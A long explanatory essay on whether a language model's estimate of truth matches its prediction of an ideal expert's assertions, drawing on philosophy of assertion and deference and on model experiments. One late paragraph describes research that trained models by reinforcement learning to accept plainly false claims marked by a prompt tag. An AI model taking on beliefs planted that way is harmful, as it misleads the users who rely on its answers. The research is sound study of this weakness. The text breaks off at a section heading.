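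Psychologists and philosophers have tried to settle the dispute by asking ordinary speakers. In experiments by John Turri, a collector called Maria wrongly thinks that she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one. Most participants answered no when asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one, which favours a rule that requires truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel noticed that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong. When they removed this detail and asked whether her statement was permissible, most participants said it was. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann later found that participants had interpreted "should" as being about what would achieve Maria's aims. When they clarified the question, the answers overwhelmingly fitted rules that don't require truth, such as the justification rule. According to the encyclopedia, the latest work favours justification but does not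 settle the matter.

These rules concern what people ought to say, while a text predictor predicts what they do say. If every writer obeyed the knowledge rule, every assertion in the training text would be true, and a model could infer S from an expert's assertion of it. But even conscientious writers can break the rule unknowingly, because a false belief can feel just like knowledge, as it did when Solinas sincerely remembered a sentence about Jerry and a raise.

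How confident a writer must be before she asserts something also depends on what is at stake for her readers, so she has no single fixed rule that a model could learn and reverse. Someone who is fairly sure that a curry contains no cheese may tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that it has none, but not tell a guest with a deadly allergy, even though her credence is the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* lists several philosophers who hold that the standard for assertion varies in this way. To infer a writer's credence from what she asserts, a model would have to know those stakes.

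### Which rule language models attribute to a speaker

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) investigated which assertion rule language models expect a speaker to follow. They used a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since people are often unaware that it is raining, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, which conflicts with the second half of the sentence. Reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet creates no conflict because the reader isn't asserting it.

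The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. They described a speaker called Robin in 12 situations, which differed in the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing with her words. For each situation, a model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four things: a statement, its negation, that she didn't know, or the statement followed by "but I don't believe that". The researchers converted the ratings into shares and averaged them over 50 statements. To judge whether a model treated a sentence as possible, they compared the sentence's share with those the model gave to plainly wrong sentences in two easy cases.

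They then compared the results with four candidate speakers. The "vanilla" speaker may say anything true. The "non-assertive" speaker may also say false things when she is reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking. The other two keep that exception, but one must also follow the justification rule when making assertions, and the other must follow the belief rule.

The belief rule fitted best for the Qwen and Gemma models and for Claude Haiku. The K2 models fitted the belief and justification rules equally well when they reasoned before answering. The most telling cases involve someone who has seen the evidence for a claim but cannot believe it, such as a visitor on a high walkway who has seen the engineering evidence that it is safe. The justification rule lets her say that it is safe, and the belief rule lets her say that it isn't. Almost all the models treated the denial as something she might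 say. When reasoning, the smallest Qwen model gave the denial an average share of 0.64 in such cases and the true statement 0.05.

The prompts in these situations stated the facts. The models distinguished "this is true" from "Robin will say this", so they did not treat every speaker as an ideal source. When Robin had no evidence and no opinion, none of the models predicted that she would assert the true statement either. But the prompts asked how likely Robin was to say something, not whether she would be entitled to say it. A model could predict that a frightened visitor would voice her fear without applying the belief rule as a standard for assertion, so the result does not conflict with the human experiments that favour justification.

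Zheng and colleagues also gave each model one of Robin's sentences and asked it to rate how likely she was to be in each situation. By Bayes' rule, if Robin would never say a sentence in a given situation, that situation should get no probability once she has said it. The models often broke this rule for the Moorean sentence. When reasoning, each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that its own predictions of Robin's speech had ruled out. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent throughout.

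The models' written reasoning suggests why. When the sentence came without a context, the models rejected it in about 70% of their reasoning texts by naming Moore's paradox or stating that assertion implies belief. They never worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model, and the open models were fairly small. Still, the deflationary argument assumes coherent probabilities, and the models' predictions of what a speaker will say were inconsistent with what they inferred from her words.

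### Silence and selection

An expert needs a reason to write about a question before she will answer it in writing. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker says that a conversation has a common ground, the set of propositions that the participants take for granted. Asserting something that is already in the common ground achieves nothing, so speakers leave it out. Obvious truths therefore go unsaid, and when someone does write about a statement, that suggests it wasn't obvious to her readers.

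Suppose a region has 1,000 bridges, of which 990 are safe. An engineer who is always right reports on all 10 unsafe bridges and on 30 safe ones that the public was worried about. Her reports declare 30 of 40 bridges safe, or 75%, although 99% of the region's bridges are safe. A model trained on her reports would learn that she says "safe" three times out of four. If it also gave 0.75 as its truth estimate for the claim that a randomly chosen bridge is safe, that estimate would be far too low, even though every report was correct.

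Given the information that she has reported on a particular bridge, the correct truth estimate is 0.75, because the report is evidence. Given the information that she has not, the correct estimate is 1, because all 960 unreported bridges are safe. She stays silent when a bridge is safe, whereas the expert with the test result stays silent because she could not decide. A model has to infer the reason for a silence from information about the writer and her audience. The audience matters because, for example, a children's encyclopedia contains many truths that a research journal would never print.

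Asking the model directly removes only part of this problem. The question "Is this bridge safe?" prompts an engineer to answer even when they would not have volunteered an opinion, but people mostly ask it about bridges that worry them, so the written answers are also about a selected group of bridges.

### Recovering meaning from how people speak

What speakers habitually leave out also affects what can be learned from text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen showed that text probabilities can be used to work out which sentences imply which others, even if speakers do not pick at random among the sentences they believe. Their more realistic speakers are cooperative in the philosopher Paul Grice's sense, meaning that they try to be truthful and informative without wasting words.

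The relation they wanted to recover is entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. In their model, a speaker with beliefs w who has already said x goes on to say y with a probability given by

P(y | x, w) ∝ exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The term i is the information that y adds for a listener who has heard x, and it is negative if the speaker believes y to be false. The term c is the cost of saying y, which is higher for long sentences. The probability of a whole text is an average over speakers with different beliefs.

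Their test for entailment uses only the probabilities of short texts, with END for the end of a text:

E(x, y) = log P(x y) − log P(x END) − log P(y y) + log P(y END)

The first two terms compare saying y after x with stopping after x. The last two compare repeating y with stopping after y. If x entails y, then saying y is equally redundant after x and after y, so the score is 0.

Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat". If a speaker is a hundred times likelier to stop than to add a sentence of this length that tells the listener nothing new, then y is a hundredth as likely as stopping after either x or y, so the score is 0. If y is instead "One of them is orange", and it is a fifth as likely as stopping after x and a hundredth as likely as stopping after itself, the score is log 20, or about 3. The score can also be near 0 when y almost contradicts x, an exception noted in later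 work.

The theorem is about a perfect model of text. Counting how often sentences follow one another would not be a practical substitute. The researchers estimated that testing four-word sentences this way would take about 10 billion training sentences, and testing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. They did detect entailment better than chance using simple models trained on an artificial language whose speakers followed the rules exactly.

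Real writers do not follow them. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to language models including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score separated entailed from non-entailed pairs well above chance, but entailed pairs had higher scores, where the theory predicts lower ones. Applying the theorem's test as written would therefore have been less accurate than guessing. Models that were better at predicting text generally showed this reversal more clearly on these collections.

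To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other writing for sentences that already followed from the five sentences before them. The rate ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. On a cautious estimate, cooperative speakers would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier point, as when a reviewer complained of a lemon in a beer and then added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a verdict on the oysters after several sentences about their faults.

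Repetition does not seem to explain the reversal. The researchers adapted the test for speakers who repeat themselves in case a listener misses something, and it still worked only in reverse. They think explanations are a more likely cause. A good explanation x makes its conclusion y easier to take in, so writers state conclusions that a speaker who avoided all redundancy would omit. This account is incomplete, because the original test worked better than the reversed one on artificial examples with "and" and "or". The models' probabilities for unusual texts, such as a sentence followed by itself, may also have been inaccurate.

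The models' probabilities did contain information about entailment, but a mistaken assumption about how people write reversed the inference. Inferring an expert's credence from the probability that she will say yes carries the same risk.

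## When a rational predictor should not match the expert

Even a model that could read an expert's credences directly would sometimes be right to hold a different credence from the one it expects her to have. Philosophers who study deference have worked out when this happens, and the experts they consider need not be people. Pettigrew and Titelbaum apply deference principles in *Deference Done Right* to highly rational agents, objective chances, a person's own future credences and the probabilities that a body of evidence supports.

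### Experts who doubt themselves

The Reflection principle extends from a person's future self to any expert. Write C for the credences of the person who defers, D for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and d for one particular set of credences she might have. Reflection requires that

C(S | D = d) = d(S)

In words, he should adopt the expert's opinions on the supposition that she has them.

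Suppose a family doctor's patient is short of breath because of a problem in either her heart or her lungs. The doctor wants to defer to whichever of two consultants is the better judge of this case. If the problem is in the heart, that is the cardiologist, whose credence that the problem is in the heart is 0.7. If it is in the lungs, that is the lung specialist, whose credence that it is in the heart is 0.4. The doctor knows both credences but not which consultant to follow. Each consultant is also unsure of the diagnosis, and therefore unsure that she is the better judge. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest, and give the same figures for two abstract possibilities, a and b.

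Modesty makes Reflection inconsistent. If the doctor supposes that the cardiologist is the better judge, he must be certain of it under that supposition, because the probability of anything given itself is 1. But Reflection requires him to share her opinion, and she is only 70% sure that she is the better judge, so he would have to be both certain and 70% sure. The same contradiction arises for anyone who thinks that the expert might be modest, so only someone who is certain that the expert isn't modest can satisfy Reflection.

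The tower property does not apply to modest experts, because its proof assumes that the expert conditions on all her information. An expert who does that knows what her information is, and so knows what her own credence should be.

Reflection can hold even for a modest expert if it is applied to only one statement at a time. Gallow discusses an example by the philosopher Haim Gaifman in which three possibilities are arranged in a ring, and the expert gives half her credence to the actual one and half to the next one along. Someone who starts with a credence of one third in each possibility can learn her credence in any one statement and adopt it consistently. But if he learns all her credences at once, he can work out which possibility is actual, while she still can't. Gallow shows that this exception disappears if each possibility is split in two according to the toss of an unrelated fair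 coin.

### A repair that permits too much

The standard repair is New Reflection:

C(S | D = d) = d(S | D = d)

The person now adopts the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. This resembles Elga's rule for gurus, where the information the expert lacks is that she is the expert. If the cardiologist learned that she was the better judge, she would become certain that the problem was in the heart. The doctor is certain of the same thing when supposing that the cardiologist is the better judge, so the contradiction disappears.

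Unfortunately, New Reflection also allows deference to an anti-expert who gives a credence of 0.2 to whichever of two possibilities is actual and 0.8 to the other. Suppose a is actual, so her credence in a is 0.2. If she learned that the expert's credence in a was 0.2, she would realise that a was actual and raise her own credence to 1. A person who starts at 50/50 and learns the same thing also moves to 1, so he agrees with her and satisfies New Reflection, even though he knows in advance that she will favour the wrong answer. New Reflection constrains what he thinks of her corrected opinions, but not what he thinks of her actual opinions, which are the ones he would get by consulting her.

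### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring that she make one's decisions, using her credences and one's own aims. Suppose a person at 50/50 must bet on a or b, and will win or lose one pound. If he chooses for himself, he expects to break even. If he lets the anti-expert choose, he is sure to lose a pound, because she always favours the wrong side. But if the family doctor lets the better judge bet on the heart or the lungs, the bet is sure to win. The judge has a credence of 0.7 in the heart when the problem is there, and 0.6 in the lungs when it is there, so she bets correctly in both cases.

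For full deference the preference must hold for every decision, including bets at long odds. Dorst and colleagues prove that it does exactly when the person satisfies a principle they call Total Trust. It concerns estimates of quantities, where an estimate is an expected value:

C's estimate of X, given that D's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

This must hold for every quantity X and every number t. A statement counts as a quantity that equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. So someone who learns that the expert's credence in a statement is at least 0.8 should also have a credence of at least 0.8 in it.

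A threshold avoids the problem that modesty creates for Reflection. A modest expert is unsure of her own exact estimate, so learning it might change her mind. Learning only that her estimate is high would plausibly either raise it or leave it unchanged. A person who learns that the expert's estimate is above the threshold can therefore put their own above it too, without having to match hers.

To prove one direction, suppose Total Trust fails for some X and t, so that the person's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is lower than t. Suppose also that there is a choice between X and a fixed sum just below t. The expert will choose X whenever her estimate is at least t, but in those cases the person thinks X is worth less than the sum, so he would rather take the sum himself than let her choose.

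The principle must cover bets as well as statements. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find an example in which a person has credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 in three possibilities and trusts an expert in the threshold sense about every statement. A bet pays 29 in the first possibility and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The person values the bet at −0.26 and wants to refuse it, but he knows that the expert would accept it, because she will value it at 0.3 or more whichever credences she has.

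Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people always expect their own estimate to score better on it than any other particular number they could report. The Brier score is one such measure, but a good Brier score alone does not justify letting the expert make every decision. In an example that Dorst and colleagues credit to Richard Pettigrew, a person has a credence of 0.8 in the first of three possibilities and 0.1 in each of the others. If the first possibility is true, the expert gives it a credence of 0.6. Otherwise, she is certain of whichever possibility is true. On whether the first possibility is true, he expects her to be more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.128 to his 0.16, where lower is better. Suppose someone offers him a ticket for 0.70 that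 pays 1 if the first possibility is true. He expects to gain 0.10 by buying it, but she would always refuse it because her credence in that possibility never exceeds 0.6.

### Full deference without equal numbers

Suppose the family doctor is at 50/50 between heart and lungs. He expects the better judge's credence that it is the heart to be

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

which is not his own credence of 0.5. He nevertheless satisfies Total Trust. Take any quantity that is worth x if the problem is in the heart and y if it is in the lungs, and suppose that x is greater than y. The better judge's estimate is 0.7x + 0.3y if it is the heart and 0.4x + 0.6y, a smaller number, if it is the lungs.

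- If t is no higher than the smaller estimate, her estimate is bound to be at least t, so the doctor learns nothing from that fact. His own estimate is 0.5x + 0.5y, which is more than 0.4x + 0.6y, and so more than t.
- If t lies above the smaller estimate but no higher than the larger one, he learns that the problem is in the heart. His estimate becomes x, which is more than 0.7x + 0.3y, and so more than t.
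- If t is higher than both estimates, hers cannot reach it, and the principle requires nothing.

The same reasoning works if y is greater than x. The doctor therefore wants the better judge to make every decision that depends on the diagnosis, even though he expects her credence to differ from his. The table shows what happens if he starts from other credences:

| Doctor's credence that it is the heart | Credence he expects the better judge to have | Total Trust |
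|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.49 | No |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.57 (four sevenths) | 0.57 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | No |

Total Trust holds for every starting credence from 0.4 to 0.7, but the two numbers match at only one point in that range. This agrees with a general theorem in the same work, which sets two conditions for Total Trust. First, the person's credences must be an average of those the expert might have. Second, each candidate's credences must be an average of the other candidates' credences and those she would have if she learned that she was the expert. For example, the cardiologist's 0.7 is halfway between the lung specialist's 0.4 and certainty.

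A critic could try to show that the difference of 0.05 would cost the doctor money. Suppose he sells, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if the problem is in the heart, and then buys it back at the better judge's price. That price is 0.70 if the problem is in the heart and 0.40 if it is in the lungs, so he expects to lose 0.05. Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that Timothy Williamson proved a general result of this kind about modest experts. They reply that a ticket whose price depends on the diagnosis is not a single option, because the buyer faces a different deal in each case. If the options are fixed in advance, no set of bets guarantees a loss for someone who satisfies Total Trust. They admit that the philosophical significance of this distinction needs more discussion.

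Regardless of the bets, the doctor has no good reason to change his estimate to 0.55. If he did, he would then expect the better judge to be at 0.565, so the two estimates would still differ. They would be equal only at 4/7 (about 0.571), and none of his evidence about the patient supports that figure.

A language model could be in the doctor's position when a user asks what the best-qualified person would think, whoever that is. If the model's truth estimate is 0.5 and it expects that person's credence to be 0.55, the difference does not show that the model is incoherent or treats her judgment as unreliable. A test that requires the two numbers to be equal could therefore, in principle, fail a model that defers to her properly.

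### Trusting an expert on some questions

Most deference is local, meaning that people trust an expert on some questions but not others. Dorst and colleagues would trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Trusting her locally means satisfying Total Trust for the quantities that depend only on the question at hand.

With local deference, equality can fail even if the expert has no doubts about her standing. One of their examples works out as follows if one imagines 400 days of forecasts:

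| Forecaster's credence in rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

Someone who knows this record should have a credence of 0.5 in rain before he hears the forecast, but he should expect the forecaster's credence to be 0.55. If he hears that hers is 0.6, he should stay at 0.5, so he doesn't satisfy Reflection. He still trusts her about rain, and would do well to let her decide whether he takes an umbrella, because it rains on two thirds of the days when her credence is at least 0.6 and on one third of the days when it is at most 0.6.

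The predictor would not let the expert make every decision for him. Suppose a ticket costs 0.55, pays 1 if it rains, and is void unless her credence in rain is 0.6. She would buy it, but he would not. The bet depends on her forecast as well as the weather, so it falls outside the question he trusts her on. Slight overconfidence like hers seems a more common reason than modesty for a predictor's credence to differ from an expert's, since few real experts have credences that exactly match the frequencies.

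An expert may also deserve deference for her judgment rather than her information. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes these cases in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A database expert has more evidence than the person consulting her, who can adopt her credence if she reasons soundly. An analyst expert is better at working out what a given body of evidence supports, and someone consulting her should follow Elga's rule and ask what she would think if she had his evidence. A specialist may often be an analyst expert for a model that has read far more than any specialist has. The model's credence can then be far from its prediction of her actual opinion, however much it relies on her judgment.

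### Truths that no ideal source could assert

An ideal source is certain of its own expertise and has complete evidence, so neither modesty nor miscalibration affects the proof about it. But assuming that such a source exists is problematic.

The statement "It is raining and nobody ever believes it" can be true, since rain often falls on the open ocean with nobody there. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 that it rained at a particular spot in the Pacific at a particular hour a thousand years ago, and is almost certain that nobody has ever had, or ever will have, an opinion on the matter. Its truth estimate for "It rained there then, and nobody ever believes that it did" should be close to 0.2.

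But an ideal source cannot assert this statement. If the source believed what it said, somebody would believe that it rained there, and the second half would be false. If the source kept silent while the statement was true, it would fail to assert a truth. The source prediction is therefore 0. Moore's paradox is milder, because anyone but Robin can sensibly say "It is raining, but Robin doesn't believe it", whereas "nobody" rules out every speaker.

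Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, discusses a related example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose someone establishes that nobody will ever find out whether a certain statement is true. That person cannot also find out whether the statement is true, so no single position is ideal for answering every question. Wright answers that philosophers who tie truth to what people could establish may deny that every statement is true or false, and then they need not accept that the example contains a truth an ideal inquirer couldn't discover. This answer doesn't work for the deflationary argument, because its proof gives every statement a truth value of 1 or 0.

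### How an ideal expert would change the facts

The statement "No ideal source exists" produces the largest possible gap between a model's credence and its source prediction. A sensible model's credence in the statement is close to 1, but its source prediction is 0 because an ideal source, if there were one, would deny it.

A rational predictor can disagree with an ideal source even about a statement that doesn't mention sources. For example, a model had good reason to think that nobody in 2025 knew exactly how the seeds of the NIST curves had been generated. But an ideal source would have known, so if one had existed, the claim would have been false and the source would have said so. Asking for the ideal source's verdict therefore replaces a question about what people knew in 2025 with one about an imaginary 2025 in which somebody knew everything.

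Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by equating a plain statement with a conditional about what would happen in certain circumstances, when those circumstances could affect whether the statement is true. Philosophers found it in attempts to define truth, such as Putnam's, who once explained a true statement as one that people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions for inquiry. The deflationary argument doesn't define truth, but Wright points out that the same problem affects someone who merely claims that the truths are exactly what an omniscient being would believe.

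*Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* (Brogaard and Salerno, 2005) reconstructs an argument by Alvin Plantinga that shows how serious the problem can be. Let Q be the statement that conditions for inquiry are ideal.

1. A statement is true exactly when ideal judges would believe it if conditions were ideal.
2. If conditions were ideal, Q would be true, so by step 1 the judges would believe Q.
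3. So ideal judges would believe Q if conditions were ideal.
4. By step 1 again, Q is true, so conditions are ideal now.

Plantinga went further, arguing that a correct theory of truth is necessarily correct, so ideal conditions must necessarily hold, and someone must necessarily exist to judge in them. Since no human being exists necessarily, he concluded that the only sensible way to hold such a theory is to believe in God. Wright observes that a parallel argument would prove the existence of an omniscient being from a harmless-looking remark about what such a being would believe, and takes this as a sign that the remark needs rewording.

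A model would make the same error if it replaced its credence in "An ideal source exists" with its prediction of what an ideal source would say. It would go from being nearly certain that no such source exists to being completely certain that one does.

Putnam later preferred conditions suited to each question. For example, someone judging whether there is a chair in his study should be in the study with the lights on, sober and with good eyesight. People also choose sources this way. As Wright says, the person best placed to judge whether Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe may be a witness at the time, and no later writer can be in that position.

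Tailoring the conditions to each statement blocks Plantinga's original argument, because the right conditions for judging one statement need not be the right ones for judging whether those conditions hold. But Brogaard and Salerno revived the argument with the statement "Conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true." This statement is true whenever conditions are ideal for judging it, so the theory implies that it is necessarily true, and therefore that every possible world must contain thinkers. *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* replies that arguments of this type are valid only on controversial metaphysical assumptions. That may rescue the theory of truth, but the examples about the rain and the seeds require only a model that gives a statement a reasonable credence and works out what the source would say, with no claims about what is necessary.

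### Restricting the argument

A defender of the deflationary argument could place the ideal source outside the world it describes. Such a source could truly say that rain fell on the Pacific and that nobody in our world ever believed it did. The estimate of truth would then equal the prediction of the source for every statement, but only because "the source asserts S" would mean the same as "S is true". No text records the assertions of a speaker outside the world, so a model could not learn how such a speaker talks. Wright similarly remarks that if a definition of truth uses "ideal conditions" to mean whatever it takes to get the answer right, anybody can accept the definition, and it doesn't constrain what truth is.

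The more useful reply keeps the source in the world and restricts the argument to statements that do not concern it. Let I be the statement that an ideal source exists, and let G be the model's information, as before. If the source always answers, then

P(the source asserts S | G, I) = P(S | G, I)

This holds without exception. In the rain example both sides are 0. Wright recommends the same form of words for omniscience: if there were an omniscient being, it would believe exactly what would be true if it existed. To get from there to the model's actual truth estimate, the defender needs a further equation:

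P(S | G, I) = P(S | G)

In words, the existence of an ideal source must not change the probability of S. Claims about a compound's boiling point meet this condition, as do claims about how someone generated a set of seeds in 1997. Most questions people ask language models about chemistry, history or medicine probably meet it too, so the restricted argument still covers a great deal.

However, besides statements about experts, the restriction excludes claims about what people don't know, such as which problems in a field are still open, and many predictions about what people will do. For example, if an ideal source announced that a company's shares would fall on Friday, investors would sell on Thursday. The problem remains even though an ideal source is very unlikely to exist, because the left side of the second equation concerns only the cases in which one does exist, and S can have any probability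 in those cases.

It isn't always clear from the wording of a statement S whether the restriction excludes it. In doubtful cases, a user has to compare the probability of S if an ideal source exists with the probability of S without that assumption. The second is the model's truth estimate, so a user who hoped to rely on the source prediction instead would need the truth estimate first.

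## Training experiments that separate true statements from reliable sources

The deflationary argument assumes that a model has an estimate of truth as well as predictions about writers. Whether training produces such an estimate is an empirical question. Ordinary text makes it hard to answer, because nobody knows exactly how reliable each writer is, and the most reliable writers are usually right, so predicting them is hard to distinguish from estimating truth. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the facts and the sources.

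### A hidden bit in four-token texts

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks on texts of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. The tokens are arbitrary, but in words a text might read "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". There are 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and each subject has one correct attribute. To generate each text, a program first draws a bit that is 1 with probability ρ and is not shown to the network. If the bit is 1, both attributes are correct. If it is 0, the program picks both attributes at random, so the text might read "capital of France, Rome, Churchill's nationality, Peruvian".

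Suppose the network has memorised every correct attribute and must predict the last token. If it ignores the bit, it does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the rest evenly. If it knows the bit, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in accurate texts and treat all attributes alike in corrupted ones. When there are many attributes, knowing the bit lowers the average loss by

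H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the hidden bit is. The gain is 1 bit when half of the texts are accurate and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The network can usually infer the hidden bit from the opening pair. For example, a text that gives Rome as the capital of France is certainly corrupted, while one that gives Paris is almost certainly accurate, because a random draw would produce Paris only one time in 512.

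In the main experiment, 99% of the texts were accurate and the network had a single layer. It learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches of texts, it had memorised the correct attributes and gave them a probability near 1 even in corrupted texts. A probe could not tell accurate texts from corrupted ones by the network's activations until about 7,500 batches, or a million texts. At about the same time, the network stopped giving correct attributes a high probability in corrupted texts.

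The two phases may occur in this order because the first reduces the loss far more. Guessing an attribute blindly gives a loss of 9 bits. Memorising the facts lowers this by about 8.8 bits on average, and the hidden bit lowers it by only another 0.08. The second phase came later when corrupted texts were rarer. It still occurred when they made up one text in a thousand, but not when there were none.

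Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the network detects a corrupted text. Its layer averages the lists of numbers that represent the subject and the attribute. After training, the lists for a subject and its correct attribute roughly cancel, so their average is closer to zero than the average for a corrupted pair. The network then rescales the average to a standard length, and a probe can separate the two kinds of text only after this step. In accurate texts, rescaling also magnifies the memorised answer to the next question, which makes the prediction more confident.

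So the network learns to store which attribute goes with which subject, and separately to estimate whether the current text matches those stored pairs. The deflationary argument treats these as the same. After "capital of France, Rome", the network assigns a low probability to "British" for Churchill, although it still stores that pair.

The effect depends on accurate claims tending to appear alongside other accurate claims. The researchers checked whether this happens in real writing, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every event mentioned. Of the labels that expressed certainty, 2.1% were "certain-false". Two events from the same article both had that label 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

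This support is weaker than it looks, because labels of this kind record whether the article presents an event as having happened. "Certain-false" therefore includes an accurate report that peace talks did not take place. The figures show that an article that mentions one non-event tends to mention others, not that an article with one error tends to contain more.

Better evidence comes from a large trained model, Llama 3 8B. When it completed a sentence about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Some of this effect may be plain distraction. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a false statement in the prompt cut the accuracy of a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 79.4% to 22.4%, but that true statements also lowered its accuracy, though by less. Ravfogel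 and colleagues partly controlled for this distraction by comparing false sentences with true ones.

### Truth or frequency

In the four-token texts, "true" means the attribute that the training texts most often pair with a subject. The experimenter could announce after training that Churchill was actually Peruvian, and that the texts whose hidden bit is 1 came from careful writers who all made the same mistake about him. The training data would be unchanged, so the network would be identical. But its internal signal would now mark the texts of careful writers rather than true texts.

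The experiment therefore shows that next-token training can produce a signal that a text agrees with what texts usually say. No measurement on this network could settle whether that signal represents truth or reliable sources, because the facts affect its data only through what the careful writers say.

The random errors also made the correct answers easier to identify. Each corrupted text had randomly chosen attributes, so no wrong answer was common enough to compete with the right one. Human errors often share a cause, which can make one wrong answer common. For example, specialists all relied on Jerry Solinas's memory of how he had made the elliptic-curve seeds.

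In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a coherent false rule, using mathematics, where the right answer does not depend on how often people write it. Krestnikov trained networks from scratch on texts that solved the same problems both correctly and incorrectly. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from matching frequencies. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every network size tested. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the solutions. The networks therefore mildly favored correct solutions only when the errors were random.

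This result is evidence against the idea that prediction alone will lead a model past a shared misconception, but it does not show that no model could get past one. The networks were small and were not trained on other texts in which the false rule led to visible problems, such as a bridge that collapsed because an engineer had used the rule.

### Labels for reliable and unreliable sources

An experiment can be more informative if the training data includes a second set of texts that shows whether a source's claims are useful. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on both kinds of text in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replacing the names of famous people with invented aliases such as "xyz". Some texts were definitions that linked an alias to a person. Others were questions and answers about that person, such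 as "What did xyz do? Queen."

Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag did not. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. The strings had no meaning before training, so the model could learn which tag to trust only by comparing definitions with answers in other texts.

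The researchers trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage contained definitions under both tags, along with questions and answers. The second contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people. They then asked the model questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it fitted the definition. The training data included no answers about these aliases, so only the tag indicated whether a definition was reliable.

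The model answered better when the definition had the reliable tag. The gap was small on ordinary questions but consistent across 20 training runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. In further experiments, the effect first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

Judging by the training loss, the model learned to predict definitions equally well under the reliable source's tag and the unreliable source's tag, yet it drew more on the reliable source when it answered questions. This matters more for the deflationary argument than the size of the gap, because it shows that predicting what a source says is different from relying on it, even in a model trained only to predict text.

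Relying on a good source differs from estimating truth. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags imperfect, so that some definitions with the reliable tag contradicted the answers and some with the unreliable tag matched them. When the reliable tag was right often enough, the model adopted wrong definitions with that tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag. The researchers conclude that the model's answers depended more on the definitions than on the contradictory questions and answers it had trained on. The best actual source led the model into error, although the training data contained the evidence to correct it.

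In the second stage, the researchers included a tag that the model had not seen before. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions under this new tag than on those under the reliable one, which does not fit the simple explanation that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. It may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag, but that would not explain why it did better with a new tag than with one that had always been accurate. The researchers say they cannot explain the result. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, so the order of training seems to matter.

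In the later paper *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to make models accept false statements that appeared under a tag in the prompt. They then tested the models on false claims from other collections, such as one that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. They used only claims that one of the models, Qwen3-8B, had rejected without the tag before this training. After training, models from three families accepted between 74% and 100% of the claims without citing the prompt, on tests that included questions about causes and consequences.

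The tag in this experiment meant "treat this as true", and it worked on statements that were plainly false. A plain description of a source can also fail to have the right effect. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's reliability as 0%. A developer who wants a label to mean "true" therefore needs to make sure that training gives it that meaning.

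### Separate forms for facts and claims

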